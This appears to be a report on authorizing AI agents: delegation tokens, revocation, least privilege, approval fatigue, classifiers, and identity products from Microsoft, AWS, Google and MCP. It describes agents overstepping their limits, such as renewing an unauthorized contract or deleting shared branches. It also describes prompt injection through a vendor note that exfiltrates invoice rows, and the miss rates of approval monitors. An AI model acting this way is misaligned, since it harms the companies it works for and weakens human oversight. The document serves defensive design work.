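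The nested names are also only as reliable as the servers that wrote them. *AI Identity* found no widely deployed token format that lets a service verify a whole delegation chain cryptographically. Two internet drafts address parts of the problem. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, observes that existing standards have no consistent way to represent an actor across different kinds of token, or to indicate whether the actor is a person, a service or an agent. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, want common rules for preserving, extending and checking a chain over successive exchanges. They define six profiles, some of which disclose only part of the chain. Those would suit a company that does not want outsiders to learn which internal agents handled a job.

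Internet drafts are working documents with no official standing, and anyone can submit one. McGuinness's version was set to expire on 1 November 2026, and the version from Prasad and colleagues expires on 17 December. A company that builds on either takes the risk that it will never be adopted.

### Taking rights back

Delegation should make it easy to cut off an agent's access. To stop an agent that uses the clerk's login, the clerk may have to change the password. To stop one that uses a shared key, the company has to replace the key, which also stops every other program that uses it. With delegation, the clerk can cancel the agent's grant and leave everything else running.

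Cancelling a grant may not cancel the tokens that came from it. Jones and colleagues describe token exchange as a one-time event that creates no tight link between the old token and the new one. A company can make a cancellation carry over to the new token, but the standard doesn't require it.

Suppose the clerk authorizes the invoice agent at 9:00, and at 9:05 the agent exchanges its token for a one-hour token for a helper agent. At 9:10 the clerk notices something wrong and cancels the grant. Unless someone has arranged to pass the cancellation on, the helper's token still works until 10:05. A helper that fetches a document every ten seconds could fetch another 330 in those 55 minutes. If it had to keep renewing a one-minute token instead, it could fetch about six.

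Making delegations expire quickly is an old remedy. Lampson and colleagues suggested a lifetime of about 30 minutes, after which the delegate has to ask for a new delegation. That may have been short enough for people at workstations in 1992, but an agent can do a great deal in half an hour. Shorter lifetimes require more renewals, and each renewal needs a running server. The researchers warned that it is very hard to make such a server both highly secure and highly available. They proposed using two sources that must agree, a secure one that issues long-lived statements and an available one that issues short-lived statements. An attacker who compromises the available source can at worst delay revocation.

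They did not solve the case of a job that continues after its user has logged out. They only sketched a stand-in for the user that would keep renewing the job's credentials until the user told it to stop. An AI agent that works overnight is such a job. OAuth handles this case with a refresh token, which a program can exchange for new access tokens without the user. RFC 8693 allows the server to issue one when an agent needs access after the original credential has expired. This keeps the job running, but it gives the company another long-lived credential that somebody has to remember to cancel.

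Ibrahim and Li avoid the problem of leftover tokens by checking the current state of every delegation at each request. If the clerk withdraws the first delegation in a chain, every later agent in the chain loses access at its next request. This requires every request to go through a central engine that everyone involved trusts. That is realistic inside one company, but a bank or a supplier is unlikely to consult the company's engine before acting on a token.

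### Agents as "first-class entities"

NIST wants organisations to treat agents "like first-class entities", each with its own identifier, credentials and permissions tied to the identity of the user or system that operates it. It argues that companies are repeating mistakes that identity specialists have spent decades correcting, such as shared passwords, permanent keys and overly broad access. On this view, companies mostly need to apply existing standards such as OAuth and SPIFFE, which issues cryptographic identities to running software.

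"First-class" describes how an agent is identified and does not give it rights of its own. The agent has a separate name so that the company can give it less authority than the person it works for. Blackburn and colleagues call an agent "a subject of authority, not a source of it".

NIST's case is strongest inside a company, which controls both the agent and the systems it uses. It is weaker when members of the public send their own agents to a website. NIST admits that a business has little control over the identity of such an agent, and may be unable to tell the agent from its user if the user has shared a password with it. NIST also concedes that people will keep sharing passwords, because it is easy, until the secure method is easy too.

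The project that Booth and colleagues outlined in February will leave out external agents from untrusted sources, at least at first. It is meant to produce a practice guide with working examples built from commercial products. The project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, uses "SI" (superintelligence) where the February paper used "AI". It reports that NCCoE has published a summary of the comments it received and is taking further feedback as it releases material.

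South and colleagues are more ambitious, because they want any outside service to be able to check an agent's credentials. Under what they call authenticated delegation, a service can verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that this person has given it the necessary permissions. Their design uses three tokens:

| Token | What it contains |
|---|---|
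| **User ID token** | The person's identity, as in an ordinary login |
| **Agent ID token** | The agent's identifier, and optionally its abilities, limitations and documentation |
| **Delegation token** | References to the other two, the limits of the delegation, and an expiry time or a way to cancel it |

The user signs the delegation token, so the credential itself contains the clerk's consent. This makes the design closer to the 1992 theory than token exchange is. The agent ID token could also have indicated to the telemedicine portal that the agent read only text.

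The design has drawbacks, many of which its inventors accept. *Position* (2025), a later version for a machine learning conference, acknowledges that the design could require repeated sign-ins and would concentrate private information with the companies that run login services. It also reports the objection that small developers may find the system impractical and choose something simpler. It answers that an imperfect system would still improve security now and could be refined later. That is reasonable, but the paper reports no trial of the design, so there is no evidence yet of how well it would work across many services.

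An agent's identity is also harder to define than a person's. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* that SPIFFE identifies the machine or container in which software runs, not the model inside it or how that model behaves. If the company replaces the invoice agent's model, the "act" field may not change, even if the new model is much easier to hijack. Operators can also copy an agent in moments. A thousand copies with one identifier would share a ceiling and a reputation, and investigators could not tell them apart, so each running copy probably needs its own identifier.

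### Identity is not authority

In a comment on NIST's post, David Forbes of Block Vector Technologies objected that "identity is not authority". A system may identify an agent correctly and give it access, but be unable to establish that the agent has authority for a particular act. Another reader pointed out that when an agent switches tools or hands work to a second agent, people may be unable to tell whether the work still matches what the user authorized, even if every identity is known and every permission is valid.

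Blackburn and colleagues make the same complaint about payments. An agent can produce a valid signature while acting outside its purpose, or after the person behind it has lost the authority to delegate. It can also sign a transaction whose details differ from the ones a person approved. They add that this isn't unique to agents, since a finance director can also pay an invoice whose account details somebody changed after it was approved.

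The objection is correct, and the 1992 theory already allows for it. A request from "the agent for the clerk" relies on the agent to quote the clerk, and the agent can misquote. Once the clerk has delegated, a hijacked agent can quote the clerk as wanting any payment, and the payment service will accept the request as coming from "the agent for the clerk". The token proves that the clerk delegated to the agent, but not that the clerk wanted this payment.

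The intersection rule still depends on identity, because a service can't look up the clerk's $50,000 limit or the agent's $5,000 ceiling without knowing who they are. The rule settles part of the question about authority by rejecting every payment outside the grant. If the grant specifies one payee, one bill and a maximum of $1,200, there is little left to dispute. If it is "handle the invoices", the token's two names are almost no help in deciding whether the grant covered a particular payment. Choosing grants that are narrow enough without making the agent useless is a separate problem.

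A company can tie approval of an important transaction to its exact terms. In ChainIT's design, software computes a digest, a short code derived from the proposed payment's payer, payee, destination account, amount and other details. Any material change produces a different digest. A person who approves the payment approves that digest, and the system issues a credential that works once, for that payment only. If a hijacked agent then swaps in another bank account, the digests don't match and the payment fails. ChainIT sells this system, and its white paper describes how it should work but reports no trial.

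An exact approval proves that somebody authorized this payment, but not that the payment is correct. If the invoice already contained the fraudster's account number when the finance manager approved it, the money goes to the fraudster even though the digest matches and the credential is valid.

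## How much an agent may do without asking

Least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975, is the usual standard for how narrow permissions should be. An engineer can read the code of conventional payment software, note each service it uses, and grant access only to those. Zhou and Zhang point out that this is harder with an agent, because the company has to grant permissions before anyone knows the plan. The agent may learn which file or tool it needs only after seeing an intermediate result.

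Suppose a clerk asks the invoice agent to sort out a printer's bill that doesn't match the order. The agent could check the company's own records, which needs only read access. It could also email the printer, which needs the right to send mail, or upload both documents to an outside comparison service, which discloses company data. Permission for all three is more than any one plan requires, but permission for only the first leaves the agent unable to finish if the records are incomplete. The least privilege the task requires therefore depends on which plan the agent chooses.

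### The subscription renewal

OpenAI gives an example of an agent acting within all its permissions. An invoice agent notices that the company's document-signing subscription, which invoice processing depends on, is about to lapse, so it tries to renew the subscription. The agent is allowed to pay this vendor, and the price is within its limit. An employee or conventional software would stop rather than renew, but the agent may infer that renewing is part of the job.

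OpenAI objects that a renewal is a contract, with legal consequences that nobody authorized. The payment service can't detect this because it processes a renewal and a printer's bill alike, as transfers of money. Permission to call a tool doesn't by itself give an agent authority for the result, because that authority depends on what the operation means outside the computer.

OpenAI recommends limiting the agent's authority to its task and requiring independent approval for anything beyond it. It also suggests that companies work out an agent's "maximum completed effect", the most serious outcome it can produce before someone else has to decide. If a payment service checks only the vendor and the amount, the agent could pay for a year's contract. If the service accepts only bills from the approved list, the worst the agent can do is pay a genuine bill at a bad time.

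Sometimes an earlier step makes a later one wrong. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send only the summary totals to the auditor. A planted instruction in a vendor's note makes the agent fill a file called report.csv with the individual rows of the invoices, and its next request is to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, and the request doesn't show that the file contains data the user said not to send.

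Even without an attacker, an agent can do more than it was asked to while staying within its permissions, as software practitioners described in interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026).

### Four ways to set the limit

The simplest design gives the agent a fixed role, such as "accounts payable", with a permanent set of permissions. Auditors can easily inspect a role, but the role has to cover every task the agent might receive, so during each task the agent also holds the permissions for all the others. NIST expects agents to worsen the old problem of overly broad access because they try many routes to a goal.

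Permissions can instead come from the task. In *The Agent Access Model*, a design published by the network company Cloudflare, Silverlock proposes that a person write a template for each kind of task, such as "reconciliation may read these three tables and post to this channel". When a task starts, the system applies the intersection rule to the template and the requester's rights, then issues a credential that expires with the task. The agent cannot negotiate for more permissions while it works.

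Templates suit recurring tasks, and software can derive the permissions for other tasks. Zhou and Zhang describe Conseca, which derives a policy from trusted context, and DRIFT, which predicts a sequence of tool calls and revises it as the work proceeds. MiniScope selects permissions to cover the plan that the agent proposes. The weakness of fitting permissions to a plan is that they will cover renewing the subscription if the plan includes it, unless somebody compares the plan with the task.

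A third design, used by Progent, checks each tool call against written conditions. Progent also requires approval before its policy can expand. In the payments office, a condition might require the bill number to be on the approved list and the amount to match. Checking calls one at a time would still miss the problem with report.csv, which built up over several steps.

Authority can also shrink during a task. Silverlock calls this mechanism the Trust Ratchet. In the payments office it might work like this:

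1. The company lists the events that trigger a restriction, such as reading suppliers' bank details, and the permissions that each event removes.
2. The agent requests the bank details.
3. The harness holds back the answer while the tool and network controls remove the agent's ability to send anything outside the company.
4. Once every control has confirmed the change, the agent receives the details. If a confirmation is missing, it does not.

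The agent gets those permissions back only in a newly authorized task. Silverlock reports no tests of the design and says that a coarse restriction will block harmless work along with attacks.

| Design | Would it stop the renewal? |
|---|---|
| **Fixed role** | No, because the role includes paying this vendor |
| **Template for the task** | Yes, if the template allows only approved bills |
| **Permissions derived from the plan** | Only if somebody notices the renewal in the plan |
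| **Conditions on each tool call** | Yes, if a condition requires an approved bill |
| **Narrowing after a risky event** | No, unless an earlier event removed the right to pay |

### Two systems with test results

Hossain and colleagues built a monitor for cases like report.csv. It records which files the agent used to make which others, without ever relying on the agent's own account. If raw invoice rows were among a file's sources, the monitor treats that file as containing them. Before an action with outside consequences, it compares the likely effect with the user's original restriction and returns "allowed", "violation" or, if its record is incomplete, "unknown". When the monitor controls execution, it blocks actions marked "violation" or "unknown".

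The researchers tested the monitor on tasks involving email, cloud documents and procurement. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations. For one agent, it reduced the rate of unsafe effects from 43.3% to 5.0%, though the agent also completed slightly fewer legitimate tasks. But the monitor needs a restriction to enforce. The user in the auditor example had said "summary totals only", but nobody had told the invoice agent not to sign contracts.

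Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how a model replaces the person who approves commands in Claude Code, a coding agent that edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. The system tries to judge what the user would have authorized. Harmless operations, such as reading a file, go ahead without review, as do edits inside the project folder, which the developer can undo. Most other actions go to the model, a classifier that receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to argue for approval, or tool outputs, where planted instructions usually arrive.

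The classifier treats anything the agent decided on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. It is meant to prevent incidents like one at Anthropic, in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in a code project). The agent moved to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the local ones.

A fast first pass flags any suspicious action, and a slower second pass rechecks the flagged ones. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the first pass alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two together blocked 0.4%. But adding the second pass also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the two passes together could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

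In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Sometimes the user had approved a similar action earlier, but Anthropic notes that "one approval isn't a pattern". The subscription renewal raises the same problem because software can easily detect that the agent is about to spend money, but not whether anyone agreed to the purchase.

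### What people do with approval prompts

When rules can't settle a request, most products ask a person, which is the main form of human oversight of agents. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are harmless, so this doesn't prove users are careless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, which suggests they read plans more closely.

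To test people's attention to permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

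Anthropic published these figures to justify making the classifier the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. Volunteers were more vigilant in a study by Hossain and colleagues, in which 80 people had no task except to judge requests, half of which were unsafe. With an ordinary prompt, they still refused only 45% of the unsafe ones. People seem to catch more when they are looking for unsafe requests than when a prompt interrupts other work.

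Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions behind them do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but by monitoring it and stepping in when something goes wrong.

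That may be partly true, but the reasons for interrupting are not very reassuring. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some corrections may have prevented harm, but the categories mostly describe people trying to get better work out of the agent. An interruption also comes too late to stop a payment that takes a second. The study covers one company's users, mostly software developers, and people who stay for 750 sessions probably differ from those who leave after ten.

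Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. The number of comments per review on specific lines of code fell by 22% from their earliest reviews to their latest. Approval of human-written code in the same projects declined over the period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. More approvals would be reasonable if the agents had improved, and Yu and colleagues can't rule that out because they had no direct measure of code quality. They think the drop in comments points to habit, though.

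Approval prompts often give people little information to judge by. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt had not shown what the command would do to the files (some reports fall into both groups).

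NIST compares this "consent fatigue" to an attack on login systems in which a thief with a stolen password keeps sending confirmation requests to the owner's phone until the owner taps "approve". An agent that asks too often likewise trains its user to approve requests without reading them. NIST adds that this defeats one purpose of asking, which is to establish that a person authorized the action. If the clerk clicks "allow" without reading the request, the clerk will appear in the record as having approved an action they never really considered.

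### An illustrative calculation

A small calculation shows how much the decline in attention matters. The workload here is invented, and the catch rates come from Anthropic's testers. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests in each of 100 sessions, and 2% of them are harmful and spread evenly. That makes 400 harmful requests, of which 100 fall within the first 50 prompts of a session and 300 come later. If the reviewer catches 17% of the first group and 5% of the second, the number that pass is:

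100 × (1 − 0.17) + 300 × (1 − 0.05) = 83 + 285 = 368

| Reviewer | Harmful requests caught | Harmful requests passed |
|---|---|---|
| **Catches 17%, falling to 5% after 50 prompts** | 32 | 368 |
| **Catches 17% throughout** | 68 | 332 |
| **Catches 50% throughout** | 200 | 200 |
| **Catches 89% throughout, like the classifier** | 356 | 44 |

A reviewer who never tires approves 332 harmful requests, and fatigue adds 36. On these figures, shorter sessions or more breaks would barely help, because people miss most of the dangerous commands from the start.

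### Asking less, and asking better

If people approve too much because they see too many prompts, fewer prompts should help. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its instructions, such as adding $12 travel insurance or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group was asked to approve each action. For another, a model screened the actions and referred only the doubtful ones to the participant. The last group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

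| Group | Average prompts | Excess actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| **Approved every action** | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| **Model screened first** | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| **Wrote rules in advance** | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The people who wrote rules saw far fewer prompts than those asked to approve every action, but they blocked the fewest excess actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most decisions, and then approved two thirds of the excess actions they were asked about. The group asked to approve every action let through only 40% of the same actions. Yan added some participants to the rule-writing group after the initial random assignment, and that group's difference from the screened group was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Still, the study found no sign that reducing prompts makes people more careful. All three groups reported a high sense of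 control, so a company can't rely on its users to notice that a system protects them poorly.

Better approval prompts are more promising. Hossain and colleagues gave volunteers one of four displays. With a short description of the action, volunteers approved 55.0% of unsafe requests. Showing the exact details cut this to 43.3%, and adding the user's original restriction and a full log cut it to 32.5%. The last display contained the same facts as the log but linked them, stating for instance that the attachment came from raw invoice rows, and this cut approvals to 24.2%. The improvement from the log to the linked display could be due to chance, but the one from the first display to the last is large.

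The typical decision, however, took 33 seconds with the linked display, compared with 16 seconds with the short description. At 33 seconds each, 200 requests would take almost two hours, so a company has time for careful review of only a few important actions. The invoice agent might ask about a changed bank account or a new contract, and rely on the approved list for everything else.

A person can also approve the whole plan at the start. NIST mentions approved "flight plans" as a way to reduce consent fatigue, and the 39% rejection rate suggests that people engage with plans. Anthropic warned in its March filing that this works only while plans are short enough to read. An early plan also can't include steps the agent thinks of later, and the renewal would probably be one of them.

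Companies can also change who reviews the agent's work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends rotating reviewers and not assigning reviews to anyone who benefits when the agent's work is approved. For example, a clerk with a backlog of invoices shouldn't be the only check on the agent that is clearing it. Yu and colleagues suggest having a second person examine long runs of approvals.

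A model can do the routine reviewing, as the classifier in Claude Code does. Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the real sessions with manual approval that its safety systems had flagged, and in 2.4% of the flagged sessions with the classifier. Users chose their own mode, so part of the gap may reflect different people doing different work. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems. OpenAI is stricter and advises companies never to use a reviewing model as the only protection against an effect that must not happen automatically.

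### Confinement or earned trust

The two models differ on how an agent's freedom should change over time. A team that treats the agent as a protected object sets limits according to the damage a compromised agent could do. Anthropic takes this approach in its filing, arguing that companies learn more by asking how far the damage would spread than by asking whether somebody could compromise the model. On this view, an agent that has paid 10,000 bills correctly gets the same limits as a newly installed one, because a planted instruction could hijack either. These limits need not mean more approval prompts, because, as Anthropic notes, a tight boundary lets the agent act more freely inside it.

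A team that treats the agent as an actor may give it more freedom as it proves itself, just as a new clerk might start with a $500 payment limit and earn a higher one after a good year. OpenAI similarly recommends starting with a clearly defined purpose and considering wider access as evidence accumulates, but it means evidence that the limits work, not that the agent behaves well. Anthropic first released its browser agent to about 1,000 subscribers, and used what it learned to build safeguards before offering the agent to all paying customers.

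Silverlock would use activity logs to adjust task templates. If an agent never uses a permission, the system proposes removing it. If an agent repeatedly fails because it lacks a permission, the system may propose adding it. A person has to approve either change, which then applies only to future tasks. Silverlock cautions that an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine, and that an unused permission may be there for a rare emergency.

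### Does a good record justify more freedom?

Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, argues that employees' discretion depends on supervision, professional duty and the prospect of losing a job or reputation. Companies can build some of these controls into software, for example by requiring a second approval. But an agent has no career to protect, so a company must predict what it will do next from its record alone.

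An agent's record can provide statistical evidence of how often it makes errors. Suppose auditors check 1,000 of the agent's payments and find no errors. If the payments are independent and future ones are like them, the auditors can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.3%, since (1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. An agent that makes 10,000 payments a month could still get up to about 30 wrong. That may be acceptable for small bills if the company can recover the money, but not for large transfers abroad.

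The calculation holds only if the agent stays the same, and a model update changes the agent. In the simulated hacking exercises that Järviniemi and colleagues ran, GPT-6 Astra behaved much worse than the older GPT-5.5, while Claude Mythos 5.1 behaved much better than Mythos 5. A company that judged a new model by its predecessor's record could have trusted it far too much or far too little. Shajari proposes that an agent should not automatically keep its authority after a significant change to its model, prompt or tools, and OpenAI likewise calls for a new security review after meaningful changes.

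A thousand clerks each have to earn trust separately, but a thousand copies of one agent with the same model, instructions and tools can share a record, so it grows much faster. The copies also share faults. If a certain invoice layout makes one copy misread the account number, the others will probably misread it the same day, so the errors are no longer independent and the 0.3% figure is too optimistic. Copies that keep their own memories also come to behave differently, which makes the record of one less relevant to the rest.

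New inputs are the most serious problem because an attacker can choose them. A thousand correct payments on legitimate invoices are almost no evidence of how the agent will handle a malicious one. Inputs can also change without an attacker. Shajari gives the example of a trading agent tested in calm markets. In a crisis, the test results no longer apply, although they are still accurate for calm markets and the agent has not changed. Shajari's system would then reduce the agent's trading limits or require human approval, and restore its authority once there is suitable evidence again. It would also reject orders queued under the old limits. Shajari has tested the system only with scripted scenarios in one simulated trading setting. These tests show that the software follows its design, but not that it prevents losses.

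An agent's record may be unreliable if it consists of approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that people may keep clicking "allow" out of habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. If reviewers catch one dangerous request in 20, a long run of approvals is better evidence of how they review than of how the agent behaves. A company that wants to reward good conduct needs audited outcomes, such as payments checked against the bank statement and the original order.

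Under those conditions, a record can justify limited freedom. After 1,000 audited payments, the company might let the invoice agent pay approved bills of up to $2,000 without asking, up from $500. The higher limit would apply only to that model with those instructions and tools, and would return to $500 if any of them changed. The agent would still have to ask before paying into a new bank account or renewing a subscription, because routine payments provide no evidence about how it handles either.

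## How deployed platforms represent agents

A company can raise or cut one agent's payment limit only if its systems can distinguish that agent from the clerk, from other software and from the agent's own copies. Whether they can depends largely on which product the company bought. Microsoft sells agent identities as Entra Agent ID, Amazon Web Services (AWS) as Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity, and Google as Agent Identity. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets agents call tools made by other companies, has its own authorization rules. Many coding agents have no identity product and run on a developer's computer under the developer's account.

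| | Entra Agent ID | AgentCore Identity | Google Agent Identity | MCP authorization | Local coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Does the agent have its own identity?** | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the developer selects it | No, only the client software does | Usually not |
| **Must a named person sponsor it?** | It needs a sponsor, but a group will do | No | No | No | No, though its owner is obvious |
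| **Can it act for a user and on its own?** | Both | Both | Both | Both | Only as its owner |
| **Where are the secrets?** | On a template that similar agents share | In a vault | In a vault | With the client, or in the local machine's settings | On the owner's machine |
| **Which identity does the target record?** | The agent, labelled as an ordinary application or user | Depends on the setup, and sometimes only the user | Agent and user, within Google Cloud and with logging on | Left to the server | The owner |
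| **Can the company suspend it separately?** | Yes, singly or by type | Through access policies | Through access policies | Depends on the authorization server | It can stop the program, but the login still works |

### Separate names, shared keys

In Entra, an agent identity is a special service principal, the type of account that Microsoft gives to software. In Microsoft's example, several sales teams deploy a "Sales Assistant Agent", and each team's assistant gets its own identity from a shared template called a blueprint. An administrator can disable one assistant or every assistant made from the blueprint. The assistants have no credentials of their own. The blueprint holds the certificate or secret used to request their tokens, so anyone who steals that secret could pose as any of them. According to Microsoft, another company's management platform can create up to 250 agents from one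 blueprint when it works without a signed-in user. Microsoft sets no such cap for its own platforms.

An Entra token can name the agent alone, or a user as the subject and the agent as the actor. Some systems accept only user accounts, so Entra can also give an agent a user account. If the company deletes the agent, this account can no longer sign in, but it stays in the directory and doesn't appear as disabled.

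AWS creates an identity for each agent that a company deploys on AgentCore, and keeps passwords and tokens in a vault. According to AWS's *AgentCore Identity terminology*, only the agent that obtained a token can retrieve it, and only when acting for the same user. This works only if AgentCore identifies the user correctly. In *Managing credentials and secrets in agentic applications with AgentCore Identity*, heeki explains that an application that calls the agent with its own AWS permissions, instead of a user's token, writes the user's identifier into a header. Only trusted callers may do this, but a bug in one of them could give the agent the wrong person's access.

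Google Cloud gives each agent a SPIFFE identity and a certificate that is valid for 24 hours. By default, tokens for Google's own services work only with that certificate, so a thief who copies a token can't use it elsewhere. The identity belongs to the cloud resource that hosts the agent, so if a company deletes an agent and deploys an identical one, the new agent gets none of the old one's permissions. But an agent keeps its identity and permissions if the company switches it to a different model on the same resource. Ramil and colleagues point out this weakness in SPIFFE.

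The Model Context Protocol (MCP) identifies the client, which is the program that connects to a tool server, rather than the agent. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), authorization is optional, and the rules cover only connections over HTTP. A server that the client starts on the same machine should instead take its credentials from the environment, which in practice often means a key in a settings file. Over HTTP, a server must reject any token meant for another service and must not pass the client's token on. But a tool server often has to call another system for the user. tianpan.co's *OAuth in MCP* (2026) criticizes the protocol for forbidding servers to pass the token on without specifying an alternative, and says companies are improvising as a result.

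MCP also lets an agent's access grow during a job. When a server refuses a request for lack of permission, the client should ask for a new token that covers the missing scope and all the scopes it requested before. This saves the user from signing in repeatedly, but it is the opposite of the Trust Ratchet, under which authority can only shrink. Silverlock adds that the protocol has no policy for individual tools or their arguments, so the harness or the tool server must supply one. The July 2026 revision did not change this. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) explains that the revision tightened several checks, such as whether a reply came from the right authorization server, but introduced no fundamentally new concepts.

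### What a sponsor can do

Of these products, only Entra requires somebody to answer for each agent. Whoever creates an agent identity must give it a sponsor, who decides whether the company still needs the agent and helps judge its behaviour after an incident. Microsoft describes the sponsor as "a human user who is accountable", but it also accepts groups, including those whose membership changes automatically, and guests from outside the company. An agent can have up to 100 sponsors. An employee who creates an agent without naming a sponsor usually becomes its sponsor. The rule therefore ensures that each agent has a sponsor listed in the directory, but not that anyone has agreed to watch the agent.

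A sponsor can disable an agent, which stops Entra from issuing it new tokens, but can't change its settings. Microsoft's documentation was inconsistent about whether sponsors can also re-enable agents. Entra Diff's *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), from a site that tracks changes to the documentation, reports that Microsoft corrected it in September to say that sponsors can't, so an owner or administrator has to do it. That seems sensible, since stopping an agent by mistake loses some working time, whereas restarting one by mistake could let a hijacked agent run again. But owners are optional, and if an agent has none, only an administrator can re-enable it.

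### One request through AWS

AWS's *Propagate user authorization context in AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* follows a request from sign-in to the target system. A salesperson asks an agent to show sales opportunities the company keeps in Salesforce, an outside service for customer records.

1. The salesperson signs in to a chat application and gets a signed token that includes the department, "Sales".
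2. The application sends the question and the token to AgentCore, which checks the token's signature, expiry, issuer and department before any of the agent's code runs.
3. AgentCore exchanges the token for an internal one that ties the salesperson to this agent. The internal token works only within AgentCore.
4. The agent asks AgentCore Identity for access to Salesforce. AgentCore Identity checks both identities, takes the company's Salesforce secret from storage, and sends Salesforce the salesperson's identity.
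5. Salesforce matches that identity to an employee and returns a token for that employee's access.
6. The agent sends its query with this token. Salesforce applies its own sharing rules and returns only the records that the salesperson may see.

Salesforce determines which records to return, so the agent's query doesn't filter by department. A planted instruction to fetch Finance's records would fail, since the salesperson can't see them either.

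However, Salesforce may not learn which agent is acting. AWS configures the exchange in step 4 with "Actor token: None", so the request includes a token for the salesperson but none for the agent. Salesforce can recognise the registered application that made the request, but several agents could share that application. AWS's launch announcement, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity now supports On-Behalf-Of (OBO) token exchange* (2026), and its *Supported authentication patterns* describe the new tokens as carrying the identities of both the user and the agent. That is true of the internal token in step 3 but apparently not of the token that Salesforce issues here.

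The missing name affects the agent's permissions as well as the records. AWS's code requests no particular scopes, so unless the company has restricted the Salesforce application, a hijacked agent could edit or delete anything the salesperson can. Salesforce also has no way to give this agent narrower permissions, such as "read only".

AWS's activity logs can omit the name of the user who made a request through an agent. In *When AI Agents Call AWS, Who Does AWS Think They Are?*, Ellin (2026) describes a case where a user asks an agent to list the company's storage folders and the log attributes the request to something like "agentcore-bot". Ellin writes for Teleport, which sells a solution to this problem.

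AWS wants the data stores to control access so that a compromised agent can't get around the rules. The one exception in its example is the search of internal documents, where the agent's own code adds the filter for the user's department. AWS acknowledges that its permission system can't enforce this filter, and suggests a separate document store for each department where stricter isolation matters.

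### The same request on a laptop

Suppose the salesperson asks an agent on a laptop the same question.

1. The salesperson has signed in to the laptop. Some weeks ago, the salesperson also signed in to Salesforce through a command-line tool, which saved a token in the home folder.
2. The harness sends the question to the model, probably on its provider's servers, and the model replies with a command for that tool.
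3. The harness checks the command against its permission settings, perhaps asks the salesperson, and runs it.
4. The tool reads the saved token and sends the query. Salesforce applies the same sharing rules and returns the same records.
5. The harness passes the records to the model, which writes the answer.

"Local" refers only to where the commands run. OpenAI points out that a local harness may still send prompts, retrieved material and tool results to the model provider.

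To Salesforce, the requests in both cases appear to come from the salesperson. The cases differ in what else the agent can reach. On AWS, it receives a temporary token for Salesforce and never handles the company's Salesforce secret. On the laptop, the operating system treats the agent's commands as the salesperson's own, so the agent may also be able to read saved logins for email, source code and the company's cloud accounts.

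A sandbox can limit this by enforcing a boundary around a running program. The operating system or a virtual machine might, for example, let the program write only to one project folder and connect only to a few approved internet addresses. Whereas an identity gives the agent its own row in the access matrix, a sandbox leaves it in the salesperson's row but empties some of the cells for requests from inside the boundary. It doesn't need Salesforce's cooperation, and it still works if the model follows a planted instruction. The boundary has to include every program that the agent starts, because otherwise the agent could use one of them to get around the restrictions.

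A sandbox has much less control over what happens at a remote service. To answer the salesperson's question, it has to let the tool read the Salesforce token and connect to Salesforce. Silverlock notes that network controls can usually identify where traffic is going but often not which operation it requests. A simple sandbox therefore can't let the agent read sales records while blocking it from deleting them. Keeping the token outside the sandbox at least prevents the agent from copying it. A separate program can add the token to approved requests as they leave, much as Google's gateway does for some of its agents.

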